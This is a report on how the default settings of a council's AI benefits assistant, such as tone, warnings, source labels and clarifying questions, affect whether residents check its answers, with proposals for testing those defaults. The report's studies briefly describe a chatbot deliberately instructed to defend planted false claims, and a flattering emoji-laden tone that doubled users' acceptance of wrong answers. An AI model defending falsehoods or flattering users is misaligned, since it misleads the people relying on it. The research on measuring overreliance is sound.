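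The chatbot's tone also mattered. Half the participants used a version that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. They checked answers no less often than the other participants, but their odds of accepting a wrong one were about twice as high. The increase for right answers was nearly as large but just missed statistical significance. A plain tone is safer for an assistant that gives out deadlines.

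Outside the laboratory, people question many of the answers they get from AI assistants. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* examined 368,644 replies to checkable answers in conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to release, mostly with ChatGPT. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. This was concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned the answer in 71% or more of their replies. They did so more often when asking for technical help or information than in writing tasks.

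The answers gave users little to check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, although the true share may be nearer 21% because the detection method wrongly flagged some answers. Only 1.3% contained a written web address. The records may be missing some links that users saw on screen, so the gap between the two figures was probably smaller in practice.

A council that reads its own logs will face the same limits as these researchers. Conversation logs do not record whether a resident opened a link, searched elsewhere or compared the answer with her letter. If she checks and finds the answer correct, her next message looks the same as one from somebody who never checked. The study also left out answers that received no reply, so it would miss a resident who reads "one month" and closes the page. The logs do show when a user asks "Are you sure?", but she is asking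 the system that made the claim to check it.

### Require some thinking first

Checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation interrupt people before they act on a first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied this idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They used steps called cognitive forcing functions, which made people wait for the AI's suggestion, request it, or commit to their own answer before seeing it. People followed wrong suggestions less often than they did with ordinary explanations, but they found the most effective versions frustrating and cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026).

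Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The steps worked least well for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may also be the most likely to accept an answer without reading it.

Some questions are better than others at reducing overreliance on language models. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not make the task feel more demanding. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. In interviews with 12 other people, participants considered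 the "what if" question more helpful, so an operator who relied on user preference would have chosen the less effective question.

Asking users for their own answer first also has a drawback, because they may cling to it. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles before seeing the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% once they saw it. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so many evidently kept their own wrong answers. An explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. No group saw the AI's answer from the start, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helped or hurt.

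This step makes little sense for the resident, who came because she doesn't know the deadline, but it suits council staff better. A benefits officer who must decide whether illness excuses a late appeal can record a provisional view before the assistant offers one. Staff who draft letters with AI could use an editor like the one Welzel and Vincent (2026) built for *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, which shows how closely a text follows the AI's suggestion. The four people who tried it became more aware of what they had reused, but four is too few to show that letters would improve.

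### Questions that make people check less

Assistants also ask questions to find out what the user needs, and these can have the opposite effect. In the main experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 180 people chose products, trips or flats with an assistant's help. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person received three recommendations, of which one met all the stated requirements and the other two each broke one.

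People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in the part of the decision that a question had covered. For instance, someone who had told the assistant that they wanted a new lock installed might overlook that the installer couldn't come within the required week.

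The council can't avoid such questions altogether, because appeal rules may differ between benefits. It should ask only for details that change the answer, then ask the user to confirm them: "This deadline is for housing benefit. Is that the benefit named at the top of your letter?" Zheng and colleagues did not test this kind of confirmation.

### Notes on where the assistant fails

A note about an AI's known weaknesses helps users decide which answers to check. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong proposed telling people how accurate an AI is on particular kinds of case. They tested this with 225 participants, who judged fake reviews, satellite images or photos of birds. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people notice the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was strong.

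These systems sorted items into categories and did not write answers, so the benefit may not carry over to an assistant. In the experiment with city photos by Li, Yang and colleagues, telling people that an AI was generally overconfident did little to help them. A description is useful only if it distinguishes between kinds of questions.

The council can write such notes from the answers its staff have already marked. If the assistant gets ordinary deadlines right 97% of the time but deadlines after a change of address right only 75% of the time, the note should go under answers about deadlines after a move: "This assistant often gets deadlines wrong for people who have moved. Please call the benefits office." At that error rate, the council might prefer to withhold the answer. The council also needs to test the note again after every model update.

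### Rewrite the warning for one answer

Instead of a general notice like ChatGPT's, the council could put this under the resident's answer:

> **Check the appeal deadline in your decision letter.** This answer's one-month deadline for housing benefit appeals comes from the council's page "Appeal a benefit decision", last reviewed on 2 September 2026: "You normally have one month from the date of your decision letter to appeal." If your letter gives a different deadline, call the benefits office before the earlier of the two dates.

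The first paragraph states the claim and the benefit it applies to, so she can notice if the assistant has misunderstood her question. The second gives the source in a form she can read in a few seconds. The third refers her to her letter, which doesn't depend on the web page being up to date, and explains what to do if the two differ.

Staff should write the instructions for checking an answer once for each subject, and software should fill in the page title, the review date and the quotation. The model then can't invent a source or suggest a check that doesn't exist. If the software can't find a sentence that supports the claim, the assistant should withhold the answer and give the user the benefits office's phone number.

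Nobody has tested this exact prompt. The evidence for quoting the passage and naming an independent check comes from experiments with other tasks, and a resident in a hurry may still skip all three paragraphs. The council should use the prompt only for questions about deadlines, amounts and eligibility, where a mistake is serious enough to justify the reading time. An answer about bin collection needs only a link to the calendar.

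## Combine the defaults and test them on users

A resident often encounters all of the council's defaults in a single answer. One default can change how she reacts to another, so settings that seemed sensible on their own may work badly together.

### How one default changes another

Some defaults reinforce each other. If the assistant uses only current council pages, a resident who checks the link under her answer will usually find the rule that applies to her. GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers only from the UK government's website, shows such links. In early tests, people followed them when they wanted more detail or reassurance, according to the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024).

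Other defaults work against each other when combined. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, showing a score for each argument made people open fewer links. Li and Aral found that highlighting uncertain text made people trust AI search answers less, but those people also clicked less and spent less time on the answers. People who distrust an answer don't always check it, and some may just stop reading.

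A reminder that appears only when confidence is low depends on good calibration. In the earlier example of 100 marked answers, a reminder set to appear below 90% confidence would miss 12 of the 26 wrong answers, and residents might treat those as approved. With the corrected labels, every answer would fall below 90%, so the reminder would appear on all of them, like a general warning.

| Combination | Possible effect | Evidence |
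|---|---|---|
| Vetted-source label with a reminder to check | The label cancels the reminder | Nobody has measured it directly |
| Confidence scores with links | People open fewer links | Villavicencio and colleagues measured a drop with one type of display |
| Explanation with links | The explanation weakens the protection from links | In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment, links cut acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points without an explanation and 6 with one |
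| Reminder only at low confidence | People assume that other answers are safe | Experiments have tested misleading confidence labels, but not missing reminders |
| Closed collection that declines some questions | People turn to a less restricted assistant | Einarsson and colleagues measured how often the assistant declined, but not what users did next |

Speed can also conflict with safeguards. GOV.UK Chat takes an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, according to the Government Digital Service (GDS) in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). GDS is considering showing the first part of an answer while the model writes the rest, but would have to redesign some safeguards first. A council that checks every claim before release would have the same problem if it showed answers early, because a resident could read a wrong deadline before the checker reached it.

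### The "official source" mark

In Copilot Studio, an operator can mark a source as official if its content is highly trusted and strictly verified. Microsoft says information from such a source can be used "directly, without verification", and the assistant starts its answer with a distinctive marker. For less trusted sources, Microsoft recommends telling users to be cautious and to check answers when appropriate.

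The mark can make residents think an answer has been vetted when only the page has. If the council marks its benefits pages as official, the resident still reads text that a model wrote from them. The search program may have picked the page for a different benefit, or the model may have dropped the word "normally". At Evrópuvefur, editors had approved every article in the collection, yet 11% of evaluations found a factual problem in an answer that did address the question. At that rate, about one in nine marked answers would be inaccurate.

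Neither Microsoft's documentation nor Blanchard and colleagues' review cites a trial of this mark. Blanchard and colleagues argue that promoting a tool as reliable or already vetted encourages users to assume its answers have been checked. They consider how labels affect skepticism an open question.

The closest evidence supports this only indirectly. In the first pilot of GOV.UK Chat, some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK brand, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). The pilot had no comparison group using an unbranded version.

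Li and Aral tested Google's own description of its AI search in a randomised comparison. The description covered pros and cons and explained that "high quality web results" reduce mistakes. It had no average effect on trust, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. People who saw it also clicked less than those who didn't. A council assistant will attract many first-time users, so these results are a reason to be cautious about any reassuring label.

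GOV.UK Chat takes the opposite approach to Microsoft's mark. Its help page, *About GOV.UK Chat*, says the assistant uses only GOV.UK guidance, but still tells people to double-check its answers. The council could do the same with a label such as "The benefits office reviewed this page in September 2026. AI wrote the answer, so compare it with the quotation below."

Microsoft's mark doesn't yet work in the product's newer mode, so an operator who wants it has to use the older mode, which allows four public websites instead of 25.

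### How many errors get through

As a rough estimate, suppose people ask 1,000 questions and the assistant performs as it did in the Evrópuvefur review by Einarsson and colleagues. With open web search, it answers 915 questions, declines the rest, and gets 15% of its answers wrong, or about 137. With the curated collection, it answers 485 and gets 11% wrong, or about 53.

Now assume users check 10% of the wrong answers and catch the error in 60% of those checks. They would catch 6% of all errors, which leaves about 129 uncaught with web search and 50 with the collection.

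But the collection also leaves 515 people without an answer. If they all try open web search, it answers about 471 of their questions and gets about 71 of those wrong. Users miss about 66 of the errors, which brings the total to 117 and removes most of the benefit of restricting the sources.

The table shows the uncaught errors at different rates of checking.

| Wrong answers that users check | Open web search | Collection, if the people it turns away stop there | Collection, if they all try open search |
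|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 137 | 53 | 124 |
| 10% | 129 | 50 | 117 |
| 30% | 113 | 44 | 102 |
| 50% | 96 | 37 | 87 |

Checking alone can't make up for weaker sources in this example. Even if users checked every wrong answer from web search, 55 errors would remain, more than the collection leaves when users check only 10%. But the collection gives only 432 right answers, compared with 778 from web search. If everyone who gets no answer from the collection then tries open search, the two together give 832 right answers.

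Only the shares answered and the accuracy rates come from the Evrópuvefur review. The other inputs are assumptions:

- **Users check 10% of wrong answers.** This is close to the 9.8% that Ding and colleagues recorded for cited answers, with a loose definition of a check.
- **They catch 60% of the errors they check.** This may be generous, given that only one of 21 people found the factual error in Zheng and colleagues' pilot.
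- **Everyone turned away tries open search.** Some will phone the council or give up, so 117 is the upper end for this scenario.
- **Open search is as accurate on these questions as on the rest.** Einarsson and colleagues don't report its accuracy on the declined questions alone. If it got more than about 18% of them wrong, the total would exceed the 129 for open search from the start.

The advantage of 117 uncaught errors over 129 also depends on the difference between 89% and 85% accuracy, which could be due to chance. If both versions were 87% accurate, open search would leave 112 uncaught errors. The collection followed by open search would still leave 117, because people would receive more answers in total.

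Better coverage would help more reliably. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope, with 90% accuracy. At those rates, 83 errors would get through, or 98 if all 120 people it turned away tried open search. The comparison is approximate because GDS often marks an answer inaccurate when it covers only part of the question.

The same method gives a rough estimate of the harm from an "official" mark. If the mark stopped all checking, only about three more errors would get through at the 10% rate, because users were catching so few, compared with 16 more at the 50% rate. The mark would do the most harm in a service that had made its answers easy to check.

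### Test the defaults before launch

The council needs to replace these assumptions with its own measurements. Before launch, it can recruit a few hundred people, give each a fictional decision letter and ask them to complete tasks such as finding the last day to appeal. Some of the assistant's answers should contain known errors, so the council can see who catches them.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar exercise for workplaces. An organisation secretly adds mistakes to an AI's advice and records whether staff notice and reject them. The paper includes no trial, but its advice on preventing harm is useful.

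1. **Choose errors that people can detect.** Take them from mistakes that staff found when marking answers, such as a deadline for the wrong benefit. The letter or a linked page should contain the right information, because a resident can't be expected to know the rule already.

2. **Keep the errors away from real claims.** Use a separate copy of the service and a fictional council. In a live service, a resident could write down the wrong date and leave before anyone could stop her. Staff exercises can be more realistic if the software blocks the letter from going out. Hunter and colleagues suggest letting staff suspend an exercise when urgent work comes in.

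3. **Randomise each default separately.** Suppose the council wants to test a quotation, a hedge and a reminder. Switching each on or off at random gives eight versions. Half of the participants see the quotation and half don't, and the same is true of the hedge and the reminder, so every participant contributes to all three comparisons.

4. **Include questions that the documents can't answer.** Let participants use any other website or assistant, and record where they go after the council's assistant declines. This would measure the switching that the calculation had to assume.

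5. **Mix right and wrong answers.** Two errors in ten answers would be closer to normal use than the half-and-half mix in many experiments. Report the results for right and wrong answers separately.

6. **Correct every error afterwards.** Show participants the right answers and explain the purpose of the test. Hunter and colleagues warn that people may otherwise become too distrustful, or switch to AI tools that the organisation doesn't monitor.

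The council should avoid asking "Do you think this answer is right?" after each answer, since the question would prompt people to check. It can ask about their doubts at the end, or ask only a randomly chosen half of them during the tasks and see whether that half behaves differently.

### What overreliance looks like

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how people come to accept a chatbot's errors, which final answers don't show. The 77 participants, from two universities, ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had given the chatbot plausible errors, such as false admission prices, and told it to defend them. A browser extension recorded scrolling, typing, copying and switching between pages.

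The researchers used software to group similar stretches of activity and compared the groups with how far each person's work reflected the errors. They found five patterns:

- When planning the trip, people who relied too much on the chatbot typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text.
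- People with low overreliance often read the task closely at the start.
- In the ranking task, heavy reliers returned to the chatbot for each item. Others read its answer once and then finished the ranking alone.
- In the summary task, heavy reliers scrolled around and pasted long passages near the end, while others edited specific places.
- Some heavy reliers paused for a long time and questioned the chatbot, but then accepted its answer.

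Given the last pattern, the council shouldn't count a resident's "Are you sure?" as a caught error when it measures skepticism from chat logs. The resident may still accept the wrong deadline.

These are correlations within particular tasks, and the council can't assume that the same behaviour causes or reveals overreliance on its own service. Copying whole paragraphs could be a useful sign among staff who draft letters, but a resident has little reason to copy "one month". The council might instead look at whether she opens the source before she starts the appeal form. It should test whether such signs predict missed errors among its recruited participants before using them in the live service.

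### Run a trial after launch

People behave differently when they have a real claim to lodge, so the council should also run a randomised trial in the live service, without planted errors. The trial should compare only versions the council would be willing to give everyone. Each user should keep the same version on later visits whenever the website recognises them.

| Measure | Test before launch | Live trial |
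|---|---|---|
| Source openings | Clicks on links and visits to other sites | Clicks on links |
| Errors caught | Planted errors that participants correct | Errors that users report or mention to staff |
| Wrong answers accepted | Planted errors in the final answer | Follow-up of answers that staff mark as wrong |
| Right answers rejected | Right answers that participants change | Calls or repeat questions about answers that were right |
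| Time | Time to complete each task | Time from the answer to the next step |
| Abandonment | Tasks that participants give up | Forms started but not finished, and visits that end after the assistant declines |

Blanchard and colleagues recommend recording attempted and successful checks separately. The live measures are weaker for this, because a click shows only an attempt. A short visit is also ambiguous, since the resident may have left once she had her answer. When staff discover that a resident received a wrong deadline, they should contact her if they can, and they can then ask whether she had noticed the error.

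Suppose 15% of users open a source now, and the council wants to detect a rise to 20%. Researchers commonly choose a sample large enough to detect a real effect of the expected size 80% of the time (80% power), while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect (5% significance). The number of users in each group is then about

7.85 × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.05² = 903

where 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance, the figures in brackets measure the random variation in each group, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. The council therefore needs about 900 users per group, or 1,800 in all. A rise from 15% to 25% would need only about 250 per group, but a rise to 17% would need about 5,300.

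If the council randomises two defaults separately, the same 1,800 users are enough to measure the effect of each. To detect whether one default changes the effect of the other by the same five points, it would need about four times as many users, or 7,200. A small council may never have that many, and would do better to test the combinations it worries about most with recruited participants.

Errors are harder to study than clicks because most answers are right. If 15% of answers are wrong and each user asks one question, the council needs 6,000 users per group for 900 to receive a wrong answer. Staff would also have to check every answer to find the wrong ones. Planted errors avoid this problem, which is the main reason to run the test before launch as well.

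The trial should last several months, so that the council can compare first visits with later ones and detect habituation.

### Why satisfaction and trust are poor substitutes

Satisfaction is much easier to measure than the number of errors users catch, but it can stay the same while accuracy changes. In GDS's first experiment with GOV.UK Chat, published in January 2024, just under 65% of 157 survey respondents were satisfied. At the time, the assistant used GPT-3.5, and its answers were less accurate than GDS wanted. By March 2026, GDS had raised accuracy to 90%, from 76% in its earliest benchmark, but the share of satisfied users in the app pilot was similar, at 64%.

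The comparison is rough. The two surveys covered different people, and the second had only 45 responses, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%. But an operator that judged the service by these two surveys would have seen no sign of the improvement.

Choosing changes by user satisfaction can make answers less reliable. GDS found that satisfaction rose when testers simulated faster answers, so a council that aimed for higher satisfaction might remove a slow check that was catching mistakes.

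Self-reported trust has a different fault, because it can rise or fall when people check more. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who reported more trust spent less time on the answers. Yet reference links raised both trust and time spent, while highlighting lowered both. The council therefore can't tell from a higher trust score whether residents are checking more or less, or whether the answers deserve that trust.

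### Evidence from live services

GOV.UK Chat is the closest real example of the council's plan. It combines a closed collection, source links on every answer and a warning. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes three opening screens in the app, which explain what the assistant covers, remind people that AI can make mistakes and say how the service uses their data. The assistant also avoids giving advice and tells people when to check the original guidance, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026).

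GDS ran two public pilots before the launch in May 2026. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. In the web pilot, the assistant gave some people no answer because it couldn't confidently interpret their wording, so GDS had it ask clarifying questions. These questions may keep people from turning to another assistant, but Zheng and colleagues found that clarifying questions can also make people check less.

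GDS reports no randomised comparison of these defaults, and its summary of the pilots has no figures for how often people opened a source or caught an error. The pilots show that an operator can run the combination at scale, but not whether the warning or the links changed what people did. If GDS had randomised the web pilot's users between two defaults, it could have detected a rise in checking of about two percentage points from 15%. In the app pilot, the smallest detectable rise would have been about nine points.

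The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which tested the live service as an outsider, was more cautious. It found the service helpful for pointing people to information but suggested that its accuracy may still be limited, according to Tax Adviser (2026). The group recommends checking the service's answers independently against one's own circumstances.

Other field evidence is scarce. Blanchard and colleagues label only one study in their table a field experiment. In that study, Dell'Acqua and colleagues trained management consultants to use AI but did not test an assistant's defaults. None of the experiments on warnings, confidence displays or links followed people for months. Li and Aral point out that only search companies can run such experiments on their own products and are unlikely to publish the results. A council controls its own assistant, so it could run the trial and publish the results.
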